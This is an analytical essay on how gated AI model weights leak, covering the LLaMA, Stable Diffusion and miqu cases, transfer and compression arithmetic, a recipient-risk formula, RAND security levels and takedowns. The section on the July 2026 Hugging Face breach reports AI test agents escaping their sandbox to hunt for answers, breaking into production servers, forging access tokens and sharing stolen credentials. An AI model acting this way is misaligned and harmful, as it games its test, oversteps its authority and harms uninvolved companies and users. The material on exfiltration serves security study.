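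These cases suggest that file size is a poor guide to whether a gate will hold, since AlphaFold 3 is tiny and Llama 3.1 405B is huge. The number of people who want a model and can run it but don't qualify for access seems to matter more. That number was large for Stable Diffusion, SDXL and LLaMA, and small for GPT-SW3 and OPT-175B. Llama 3.1 405B fits this pattern less well because few people could run it, but an accidental exposure needs only one person to notice it. The number of recipients should also matter, because each one could leak the weights, but developers rarely publish it, so most of these models can't be compared this way.

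### Why the cases give no leak rate

| Model | Who could get the weights | What happened | How the files got out | Was an open release planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Approved researchers | No known leak | – | None announced |
| Stable Diffusion | Approved researchers | Leaked after about a week | 4chan; leaker unknown | Yes, soon |
| NovelAI's image models | Nobody outside the company | Stolen three days after launch | Break-in, then a torrent | No |
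| LLaMA | Approved researchers | Leaked about a week after the announcement | Torrent on 4chan | None announced |
| GPT-SW3 | Approved Nordic research users | No known leak in about six months | – | Possibly, depending on the trial |
| SDXL 0.9 | Approved researchers | Leaked after about two weeks | File sharing; leaker unknown | Yes, within weeks |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta and probably some launch partners | Reportedly leaked a day before release | Exposed repository, then 4chan | Yes, the next day |
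| AlphaFold 3 | Approved academic researchers | No known leak | – | None announced |

Four of the seven gated releases in the table leaked (NovelAI is excluded because it had no gate). That 57% is not a reliable estimate of how often gated releases leak, because the table includes only releases that people wrote about, and leaks are more likely to be written about. Suppose developers had run 100 strict gates in the same period. The true rate would be 4% if only these four failed, but 52% if half of the other 96 also leaked through colleagues passing copies to each other. Nobody has the count needed to determine the actual rate.

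Incident records do not show how often gated weights leak, because they are built on news reports. The AI Incident Database entry on Stable Diffusion rests on a single article from the technology site TechCrunch. The entry's title is about deepfakes, and only its description mentions the leak. If nobody had made deepfakes with the model in its first week, the leak might have no entry at all. The OECD's monitor also collects its incidents automatically from the news. Neither source is likely to record a university that stores gated weights properly for three years, because journalists would have nothing to report.

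The times in the table are also biased, probably towards fast leaks. A copy that appears two years after a model's launch, when better models are free to download, may attract so little interest that nobody writes about it. Gates also last for different periods. Stability AI meant to restrict Stable Diffusion for only a few weeks, and AI Sweden opened GPT-SW3 after six months, so it could no longer leak. A fair comparison would need the number of recipients, the months each gate lasted, and some way to detect private copies.

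## Why a file escapes more easily than a physical good

Private copies of gated weights are hard to count because copying a file takes nothing away from the person who already has it. Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else, as with a recipe but not a sandwich. They call a good excludable if its owner can stop other people from using it. Weights are always non-rival, but they are fairly excludable until the developer hands out copies.

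### Chips and weights compared

AI chips are a useful comparison because running a model takes both chips and weights, and governments have tried to restrict both. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares the two in detail. It argues that a government hoping to regulate AI should pay particular attention to computing hardware, because outsiders can find, withhold and count it more easily than any other part of AI development.

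Chips are rival, since nobody else can use a chip's capacity while one customer's calculation occupies it. They are also excludable: whoever has a chip can disconnect it from the network, and an owner who discovers a hacker using it can throw the hacker out. Published data and algorithms are harder to control, a difficulty for which Sastry and colleagues borrow the term "copy problem". They give the example of a research paper, which anyone who has downloaded it can share at almost no cost, even if the original website deletes it. The same applies to model weights.

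Sastry and colleagues rate chips high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. They rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability and high on concentration of supply. The medium rating makes sense as an average, since excludability is high while the weights stay on the developer's servers and close to zero once they are on a torrent, as LLaMA's were. Supply is concentrated because few organisations can make the best models, but that matters less once anyone can copy them.

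The table compares chips and weights on six points. Larger files or better monitoring could shrink the differences of degree, but not the differences of kind.

| Property | AI chip | Model weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making one more | Needs a specialised factory | Needs disk space and some time | Kind |
| The owner's original after a loss | Gone | Still there | Kind |
| Signs of a loss | An empty slot | Perhaps a record of a large transfer | Degree |
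| Counting units | Inspectors can check them against a list | No complete list exists | Kind |
| Transport | Freight | A network connection or a portable drive | Degree |
| Seizing one | Leaves one fewer in use | Changes little if other copies exist | Kind |

A file is harder to contain than a chip because anyone who has the file can copy it, whereas owning a chip doesn't help anyone make a second one. According to Sastry and colleagues, one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces. If customs officers seize a crate of chips, the buyer will therefore struggle to replace them. If police seized one of a thousand computers sharing a model, the other 999 would still have complete copies, and the owner of the seized machine could download the model again that evening.

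A manufacturer can track chips because it knows how many it made and can give each server a serial number. Even so, US prosecutors allege that smugglers diverted Nvidia-powered servers to China and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummies for inspectors to find, as Fortune (2026) reported. One defendant pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). If the allegation is true, physical controls can fail on a large scale, but the smugglers still had to account for the missing servers. A recipient who leaks weights has nothing missing to account for. An inspector could find an approved laboratory's copy where it should be and still not know whether another copy had left the building.

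The owner of a model may not notice that its weights have been copied. Jain, Go and Mahajan's *CLOAKLM* (2026) points out that a model serving customers stays in the memory of its chips for long periods, often in someone else's data centre. The paper cites research in which an attacker copied data out of that memory without interrupting the service. The difference from physical goods is one of degree, because a careless warehouse can lose a box of chips without noticing, and a company that watches its network closely may catch a transfer of several hundred gigabytes. But a developer running a gated release can't watch the networks of all its recipients, so it usually learns of a leak only when the public does.

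The people who use a leaked copy are also hard to find, because running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it. Sastry and colleagues note that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that are often visible from the air. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. The hardware needed to run a copy could be in almost any data centre or, for a small model, in somebody's home.

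### How long a copy takes

The size of a set of weights is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. The four LLaMA models have 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion weights, or 117.4 billion in total. Meta stored each weight in two bytes (16 bits), so the files should come to about 235 GB. When Shawn Presser (shawwn) built the first mirror, he recorded an actual total of 235,164,838,073 bytes.

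The whole set takes about 18 minutes to download at the peak speed of Meta's link (220 MB/s), 98 minutes at the speed of Presser's mirror (40 MB/s), and almost six hours at the speed of the early torrent (11 MB/s). The mirror's speed, equal to 320 megabits per second, is ordinary for a good home connection.

LLaMA is small by the standards of late 2026. In October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A trillion weights take up 2 TB at 16 bits each, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. Published files fit this arithmetic reasonably well. *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (Willison, 2025) gives the size of another trillion-weight model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as 958.52 GB, or about one byte per weight.

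Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the download at 1.56 TB, or about four and a half bits per weight. K3 has 24 times as many weights as the four LLaMA models together, but its files are less than seven times as large.

| Files | Size | At 220 MB/s | At 40 MB/s | At 11 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four LLaMA models, 16 bits | 235 GB | 18 minutes | 98 minutes | 6 hours |
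| LLaMA 65B alone, 16 bits | 130 GB | 10 minutes | 54 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| LLaMA 65B alone, 4 bits | 33 GB | 2.5 minutes | 14 minutes | 49 minutes |
| A trillion-weight model, 16 bits | 2 TB | 2.5 hours | 14 hours | 51 hours |
| A trillion-weight model, 4 bits | 500 GB | 38 minutes | 3.5 hours | 13 hours |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 2 hours | 11 hours | 39 hours |

Even the slowest transfer in this table takes little more than two days and can run unattended. K3 would also fit on a pocket-sized 2 TB drive.

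A developer could make transfer slower, but that conflicts with the purpose of a gated release. Approved researchers need to download the files in a reasonable time, and some need to move them again, for example from a university's storage to a rented GPU. Any connection fast enough for them is also fast enough for a leaker. Large file size is a more useful protection when the weights never leave the developer, because the company can limit how much data flows out of its servers.

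### What quantization and compression change

Anyone who holds a model file can shrink it without the developer's help through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A smuggled chip or server cannot be shrunk in a similar way. At 16 bits per weight, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes up 130 GB, too much for a GPU with 80 GB of memory. At 8 bits it takes up 65 GB, which is why an early user could run it on one rented card. At 4 bits it takes up about 33 GB, small enough to split across two gaming cards with 24 GB each. Quality suffers somewhat, but the smaller file is quicker to send and many more people can use it.

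Most of this reduction in size is available only once. According to Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K3*, the company trained K3 in the later stages to adapt to the rounding that 4-bit weights require. Converting the published 4-bit files to another 4-bit format would leave them about the same size. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts K3's successor, which has the same number of weights, at about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. A leaker in 2023 could cut a model to a quarter of its published size, but many developers now do this before publishing.

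*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) reports that a thief might compress model weights much further than ordinary quantization does. Ordinary quantization has to produce a model that still runs well, but a thief can accept a damaged file and repair it later with some extra training. Under those conditions, the paper concludes, an attacker could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller, and an illicit transfer that would have taken months might take days.

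In their scenario, an intruder who has broken into a developer's server needs months to transfer the weights because the data must leave slowly to avoid detection. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 TB, whose users receive text and images, their assumptions give about 118 days for the full file and under four days for one compressed 32 times. If users receive only text, less data can leave unnoticed, and the same compression cuts the time from about 16 years to about six months. "Months to days" therefore describes services that send text and images better than those that send only text.

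How much the saved time helps the thief depends on how likely the developer is to notice. If the chance of detection on any day is *p*, the chance of finishing a *T*-day transfer undetected is (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues assumed a daily chance of 0.1%. At that rate, an intruder would finish a 118-day transfer undetected about 89% of the time, so compression adds only about ten percentage points. With a 2% daily chance, compression would raise the success rate from about 9% to 93%. Brown and colleagues describe their 0.1% figure as highly dependent on the situation, and they acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the possibility that a busier intruder is easier to catch.

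The evidence that a compressed model still works is also limited. The paper's best result comes from a model with 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. After being compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 56.5% for the original. This compression makes the model about 14 times smaller than it is with 16-bit weights, slightly less than the 16 times given in the paper's summary. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. Random weights that received the same retraining scored 25.6%, about as good as guessing, so the compressed file must have kept most of the original model's knowledge.

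A model with 7 billion weights did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although it received only a twentieth as much retraining. The claim of 100 times compression rests on a 70-billion-weight model whose weights stayed numerically close to the originals after heavy compression. Brown and colleagues did not fully test how well that model could still answer questions. They suggest that larger models may compress better, but this does not show that a leading model would still work well if made 100 times smaller.

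The finding matters less for a gated release, because an approved recipient already has the whole file and the developer's permission to download it, and so doesn't need to smuggle it out in small pieces. Compression is a bigger concern for developers that keep their weights in-house and rely on the files' size to give them time to catch a thief.

### What a copied file lacks

Very large models are easy to copy but expensive to run. Hyperstack, a GPU rental company, reported that the official minimum for Moonshot's K3 is eight Nvidia B300 chips or 16 B200s, and that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for regular service. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older H100s, which rent for $64 an hour in total, compared with $1.50 an hour for the largest LLaMA in 2023.

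This would deter most hobbyists, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. Hyperstack had the model answering requests within 11 minutes of starting the software. Some large models need less hardware. Stanciuc reports that a quantized version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four B200s or B300s. The hardware barrier also tends to fall as chips improve, and someone who can't run a leaked model today can keep the file until they can.

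Costly hardware makes oversight by cloud companies more useful, because someone who needs 16 expensive chips to run a leaked model will probably have to rent them. A very large model would therefore be harder to use openly than LLaMA was.

Several companies can run the same weights at once. When Moonshot released K3, Willison found seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models, mostly at the same price as Moonshot. K3 is an open-weight model, so nothing was leaked, but the example shows how little one company's use of the weights interferes with another's. Each provider still had to supply its own chips. A competitor running a stolen model would likewise avoid the enormous cost of training but pay for computing on every answer, just as the developer does. Jain and colleagues therefore overstate the threat when they warn that a competitor could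 offer a stolen model at "negligible marginal cost" and eliminate the original developer's advantage entirely.

Sastry and colleagues describe AI development as skilled staff combining data, algorithms and computing power. The weights are the product of that work. Someone who obtains them can adapt them, but does not get the training data, the unpublished methods or the team that is building the next version.

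A stolen copy therefore becomes outdated quickly. Moonshot AI published K3's weights on 27 July 2026 and those of its successor, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, on 5 November. According to 问舟, K3 performed 0.9% above average and the newer model 5.1% above average on Agent Arena, which ranks models using real sessions in which people give them work. Someone who went to great trouble to steal K3 in July would have had an outdated model a little over three months later.

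Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models match the best closed ones after about four months. This is an average across tests of general ability, and a model that is unusually good at one task might keep its lead for longer. Still, the estimate suggests that a leaked copy of a leading model would have a commercial advantage over free models for only a few months.

Ageing does less to limit misuse of a leaked model, because the copy keeps all its abilities. A model that can assist with a cyberattack in March can still do so in July, even if better models are available by then, although defenders may have improved their software in the meantime.

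## Why recipients are the weak point

A copy of a model's weights is only as safe as the person or organisation holding it, however well the developer guards its own servers. A developer that approves 50 laboratories depends on the passwords, storage and staff of all 50, and it probably won't notice when security fails at one of them.

### A simple model of the risk

Suppose that *n* recipients hold the weights, and that each leaks at a constant average rate of λ per year, independently of the others. One recipient gets through *T* years without a leak with probability e^(−λT). The weights stay contained only if all *n* recipients manage this, and multiplying their chances together gives e^(−nλT). The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

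P = 1 − e^(−nλT)

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights each year, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 18% with 20 recipients and above 99.9% with 1,000. The average wait for the first leak is 1/(nλ) years, where n is the number of recipients and λ is the annual leak rate per recipient. That is five years for 20 recipients and about 37 days for 1,000.

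| Recipients | Chance of a leak in a year, λ = 0.1% | λ = 1% | λ = 5% | Average wait at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 20 years |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 63% | 5 years |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 37 days |

The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate. But even without a reliable value for λ, the formula shows how little the developer's own precautions matter once many other people have the file. If a developer is exactly as careful as each of its 100 recipients, there are 101 holders at 1% each. If the developer then made its own systems perfectly secure, the chance of a leak within a year would fall from 63.6% to 63.2%.

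How long recipients keep the weights matters as much as how many recipients there are. Twenty recipients who keep their copies for five years give the same 63% chance of a leak as 100 recipients who keep theirs for one. A research project may need the weights for only a few months, but the copy stays on the disk until somebody deletes it, and the first LLaMA licence did not require anyone to delete it.

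### Where the model is too simple

LLaMA shows that the leak rate is not constant. Its weights reached 4chan within a week of the first approvals, and probably sooner. A 50% chance of a leak within a week would require each of 1,000 recipients to leak at a believable rate of about 3.6% a year. With only 20 recipients, each would need to leak almost twice a year, which is implausible. Either Meta had approved many people by then, or the risk is concentrated in the first days, when demand is highest and the files are new.

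The leak rate also varies between models. If 1,000 research groups have held the weights of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein model, for the two years since its release, a 1% annual leak rate per group would predict about 20 leaks, and even a 0.15% rate would give a 95% chance of at least one. No public leak is known. If the guess of 1,000 groups is roughly right and leaks tend to become public, biologists with AlphaFold 3 are much less likely to leak the weights than the formula's 1% implies.

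Recipients' risks of leaking are not independent, partly because when hobbyists want a model badly, all its recipients face more temptation and more requests at once. Suppose half of all gated models are popular and have a leak rate of 2% per recipient, while the other half never leak because nobody wants them. The average rate is still 1%, but a developer with 1,000 recipients who doesn't know which kind of model it has faces a 50% chance of a leak, rather than the near certainty that follows from assuming independent risks. With 20 recipients, the chance falls only from 18% to 17%. Shared risks concentrate leaks, so some models leak many times and others never do.

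Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak the weights, so the formula should use the sum of their individual rates instead of nλ. Suppose 19 recipients each have a rate of 0.1% a year, and the twentieth, who keeps the weights on a shared drive with a weak password, has a rate of 20%. The chance of a leak within a year is 19.7%. If the 19 careful recipients halved their rates, it would fall to 18.9%, whereas rejecting the careless one would reduce it to 1.9%. Vetting is therefore very useful if it can identify the least careful applicant, but an application form that asks for a name, an employer and a country is unlikely to do that.

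A single recipient is hard to define. A developer may approve a company or a university, but hundreds of people there may be able to open the files, and any of them could leak the weights. If 20 approved organisations each give access to 200 people, 4,000 people can leak the weights. Even if each person had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so each year, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about 33%.

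The formula also treats leaks as accidents that strike at random, like burst pipes. Someone who sets out to steal the weights will look for the easiest place to take them from. If a given intruder could break into one holder in ten, a developer that keeps the only copy has a 90% chance of being safe. With 20 equally secure holders, the chance that at least one of them is vulnerable is 88%. (That would count as theft, but the developer loses control of the weights either way.)

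### The miqu leak

Miqu, a model that appeared on Hugging Face around 28 January 2024, is the clearest example of an individual leaking a model that had been entrusted to an organisation. An account named after the model uploaded it, and on the same day an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan. The uploader did not say who had trained the model, but VentureBeat noted that its prompt-formatting instructions matched Mistral's, and people soon guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized".

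Miqu attracted attention because it performed well. The Decoder reported that in most early tests by users, it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best openly published model, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked miqu deliberately, which was plausible because the company had released Mixtral through a torrent.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, ended the speculation on 31 January with a post on X, which Dataconomy (2024) reproduced. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mistral finished the main part of training on the day it released its first open model, Mistral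 7B, in September 2023. The weights became public about four months after they were ready.

Mistral did not try to recall the files. Mensch instead opened a discussion on the page hosting them, titled *Might consider attribution*, a joke about the uploader's failure to credit the company. One person in the thread called the model stolen and told the others to stop demanding more from a company that had let the upload stay. In another post, *Ethical issue(s)*, a user argued that it would be better to remove the model unless the uploader explained where it came from, because leaving it up would discourage other companies from contributing. Mensch's Hugging Face profile page, *Arthur Mensch*, still listed his discussion about ten months later, which suggests that the upload was still there.

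By the time Mensch confirmed the leak, a takedown would have achieved little because users had already converted the compressed files back to 16 bits per weight. The conversion doesn't recover the precision lost in quantization, but ordinary software can train the resulting file further. One participant in Mensch's thread wrote that Mistral had given its partners only a quantized version. If so, sharing a lower-quality copy did not prevent people from adapting the model.

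Mistral probably also had less to lose than most developers. The model was several months old, Mensch hinted at better ones to come, and many people learned from the leak that his company could build something close to GPT-4. He described the model as "distributed quite openly". He may have been playing down an embarrassment, but the phrase may also mean that Mistral had taken few precautions with a model it did not consider especially valuable.

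Vetting would have done little to prevent this leak. Mistral could check that a customer was a real business with a good reason to want the model, and presumably did, but it could not assess every employee who might open the files. The customer may not have known that this one was a risk. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had helped to identify the customer.

The leak would also have been unlikely if the leak rate were 1% a year per recipient. If "a few selected customers" means five, the chance of a leak within four months would be only 1.7%. A single case can't establish a higher rate, especially when people know about it only because the weights leaked. Still, limiting access to a few customers did not keep these weights private.

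### What RAND's security levels ask of a recipient

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the best-known attempt to define good security for weights. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry, national security agencies and elsewhere. The report lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

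RAND's report, written mainly for developers guarding leading models, counts one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, citing news reports about LLaMA and miqu. In both cases the weights apparently got out through a recipient rather than a break-in at the developer. RAND also lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways an attacker can bypass a developer's main defences, and a gated release deliberately creates such copies.

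| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of its requirements | Difficulty for a gated release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Control and log access to sensitive files | Slight; most organisations can do this |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights on servers only and monitor every copy | Every recipient must do it, and the developer can't see whether they do |
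| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | Recipients get the files themselves |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolate the storage and limit its output rate in hardware | Beyond nearly all recipients |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except in production | RAND considered this level unachievable for anyone in 2024 |

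The important step for gated releases is from RAND's SL2 to SL3. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An employee could therefore post the weights on 4chan even if the organisation met every SL2 requirement. To reach SL3, the organisation has to restrict what its staff can do with the files.

A developer can fairly easily keep most of its staff from copying the weights. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights, so employees can work through an interface that runs the model or answers questions about it. Researchers who apply for gated weights, however, often need the weights themselves for their work. A recipient could build a restricted interface for its own researchers, but this would take away some of the freedom that made the download attractive, and the developer would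 have to trust that the recipient had done it.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A gated release to 100 organisations exceeds the stricter limit even if only one person at each can open the files.

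The levels also require people and money. At SL2 an organisation needs qualified security staff available at all times and outside reviews of its defences. SL3 adds a programme for detecting insider threats, regular searches of the premises for unauthorised devices, and attacks staged by an elite outside team. RAND includes a model running at a separate organisation, such as on a customer's own servers, among the five environments that need protection. But it is hard to imagine a university department doing all this for a language model it downloaded for a doctoral project. Students arrive and leave, research groups share computing clusters, and the people who want the weights rarely manage the network. A large bank running a model on its own machines may be better at security than a young AI company, but it may also have far more employees who can reach the files.

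These arguments are based on how universities and corporate customers work, because there seems to be no survey of how they store gated weights. A developer could collect this evidence by asking applicants where they will keep the files and who will have access, and later asking some of them for proof. The answers would also help the developer find the one careless recipient who accounts for most of the risk.

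### Developers have problems too

A fair comparison between recipients and developers has to account for developers' own security lapses. Many of RAND's experts believed that organisations had already adopted many of the measures in its lower security levels. A later RAND report, about protecting the unpublished methods behind AI models, suggests that most leading developers might already follow its lower-level measures. Neither claim is based on an inspection. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. The speaker expects this to become rarer, but the practice would fail RAND's second security level.

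In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights of its most capable models, mainly against skilled non-state attackers. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems. These controls work only while the weights stay on the developer's systems, so they can't protect copies sent to approved recipients.

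Experts also consider much of the work unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what the field should do next. Their ten most important tasks included hardware that shields weights while a model is running (ranked fourth) and a tamper-proof module for storing weights (eighth). Either could eventually make a recipient's copy harder to steal, but few of the universities applying for gated models today are likely to have anything like them.

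OpenAI's response to an incident in the summer of 2026 is one example of how a developer handles its own copies in an emergency. After discovering that one of its internal research models had broken into another company, OpenAI shut down that model's family and locked down the weights by 23 July. It then found another checkpoint from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. The company moved the weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

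So even a developer with full authority over its own machines needed six more days to find one rarely used copy, which it could then delete. A developer that has sent weights to 100 organisations has no authority to search their machines. It can email them to ask them to delete their copies, but it will learn only what they choose to tell it.

### Models inside phone apps

An app that runs a model on the user's phone has to include the weights, so everyone who installs it is a recipient. Users don't have to apply for access, and the formula's *n* can reach millions. Most of them will never look for the model file, but the developer cannot exclude the few who will.

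Phone apps are unusual in that researchers have measured how many models lack protection. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues searched 46,753 popular Android apps from US and Chinese app markets and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the device. In 41% of these apps, the models had no protection, so anyone could take them out of the app's installation file. Encrypted models can also be extracted, because an app has to decrypt its model before using it. By watching apps while they ran, the researchers recovered models from 66% of the protected apps they tested.

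These figures are several years old and date from when phone models did small jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. They can't be used to estimate the share of universities that store LLaMA carelessly. But they do show that, in two out of five apps, a large group of companies did nothing to protect the weights, even though they owned them and wanted to keep them private. Approved recipients of someone else's model have even less reason to protect it, since a leak mainly harms the developer.

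### Hosting platforms and the July 2026 break-in

A developer that gates a model through Hugging Face uploads the weights to the platform before approving anyone. The platform is therefore a recipient too, and one of the most important, because it holds restricted models from many developers. A break-in there could expose all of those models, however strictly each developer had vetted its applicants.

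Hugging Face has had at least two serious intrusions. In the earlier one, described in TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, the company suspected someone had obtained secrets belonging to Spaces, the part of the site where people run AI applications. It revoked some access tokens, strings of characters that let a program log in as a particular user.

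The second began with a test at OpenAI of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The AI agents taking the test escaped onto the internet to look for the answers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July 2026 and Hugging Face's first public notice to 16 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

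It is unclear whether the intruders also reached gated or private models. Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, and no evidence of tampering with public models. That doesn't rule out copying of gated or private models. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

According to its later, more detailed timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the test. No other "customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages" were affected. This appears to cover gated models uploaded by developers, since they are customer content, but the statement does not mention gated or private models by name. On this evidence, the agents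 probably did not copy any restricted weights.

That conclusion rests on Hugging Face's own logs. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its database by the machines it examined, but Dubach stresses in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this does not prove no data got out. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, but the agents opened one secret that contained 136 keys.

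OpenAI describes how one of the agents forged an access token, using signing material taken from Hugging Face's production systems, and downloaded a private 731 MB file from a user's account. Others copied rows from private datasets. A forged token like this might also have opened a private model, but the agents wanted the answers to a test and had no use for another company's weights. A human intruder with the same access could have had quite different priorities, so the outcome reflects the agents' task more than how well the platform protected gated models.

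The same episode revealed a weakness on the users' side. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked and shared them with the other agents. In May, agents in an unrelated test had found six more on the open internet. Since Hugging Face ties permission for a gated model to an account, anyone with an approved user's token can download what that user can until somebody revokes it, much like the presigned link in the LLaMA leak. There is no sign that any of these users had access to gated weights, but a stranger could log in under a user's name without that user intending a leak or knowing about one. A stranger who used a stolen token to download a gated model would have the file, unlike in the access leak involving Anthropic's Mythos.

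One of the agents also took control of a program hosted on Modal, which rents out computing power, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. A Modal customer had left the program open to anyone on the internet without a password, and Modal's own platform was not breached. The program belonged to a security benchmark and, as far as anyone has reported, held no restricted model. A laboratory that runs gated weights on a rented server could make the same mistake, and the model's developer would have no part in causing or discovering it.

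## What a developer can do after a leak

After a leak, a developer can ask websites to remove copies, take legal action, or try to find out which recipient the weights came from. Removal requests work fairly well on websites, where an operator can delete the file, but badly on torrents, which have no single operator who can do so.

### How a torrent keeps a file available

Anyone who shares a model by torrent first creates a small description of it, which includes a hash of each piece of the data. The four LLaMA models total 235 GB, which would make about 14,000 pieces of 16 MiB each. The original version of the format uses 20 bytes per hash, so a list of about 280 KB is enough to check the whole set.

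A downloader's software requests different pieces from many people at once and discards any that don't match the list, so a stranger who sends bad pieces can slow the download but can't alter the weights. The software also starts sharing pieces before it has the whole file. People who keep sharing a complete copy are called seeders.

Participants usually find each other through a tracker, a server that keeps a list of who is sharing which torrent. The tracker doesn't hold the weights. *LibreAGI* (박정환, 2026) explains that the hash identifying a torrent depends only on the description of the files, not on the tracker's address. If one tracker closes, anyone who has the description can bring the same group of sharers together on another. Many torrents also work without a tracker, because the participants' own computers keep the list.

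To make a leaked torrent unavailable, a developer would have to persuade nearly all its seeders to stop. Suppose each is online 20% of the time, independently of the others. With 30 seeders, the chance that at least one is online at a given moment is 99.9%. If half of them stopped, it would still be 96%. With five it would be 67%, and a downloader who found none online could wait until one returned.

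Torrents die when people lose interest. llama.garden, a site that lists model torrents, lets users report that one has no seeders, which means nobody can download it. A leaked model could disappear from the network this way, although anyone who still has the files can start sharing them again.

### Meta's takedowns

Meta first asked websites to take material down. Around 6 March 2023, osanseviero announced on Hugging Face, in *Legal issue(s)*, that Meta had asked the platform to remove a Space, an application that a user runs there. Meta called the Space an unauthorised distribution that infringed its copyright. Hugging Face was investigating, and asked Meta and the Space's owner to comment in public. The announcement also linked to a discussion in another user's LLaMA repository, but a later visitor found the link dead.

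Vice reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had warned users not to upload the weights. Vice said the repository was on GitHub, but the notice it quoted matches the one on Hugging Face almost word for word, so Vice probably named the wrong site. The repository was offline by the time Vice published the article.

Two weeks later, Meta acted against llama-dl, the GitHub project in which Shawn Presser had published his download script. OpSec Online, acting for Meta, sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March. The notice relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that protects websites from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they follow its rules on removing material. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* stresses how important this protection is to the company. A website that receives a valid-looking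 notice therefore has a strong reason to comply and little reason to check whether the claim is correct.

This claim was open to challenge. The project contained only a script and some notes, and the weights were on Presser's mirror at another company. That may be why Meta's agent accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of Meta's property. GitHub warns copyright owners in its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* that facts, including data, are generally not copyrightable, and neither are web addresses. The weights are arguably data, and the most useful part of the script was a web address.

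GitHub nevertheless applied the notice to 403 repositories. Hundreds of users had made their own copies, called forks, of the llama-dl script. Meta's agent wrote that it had looked at a "representative number" of forks and believed that all or most infringed as much as the original. GitHub accepts such a statement when a project and its forks number more than 100, and it processed the whole group together. The takedown did not affect the torrent.

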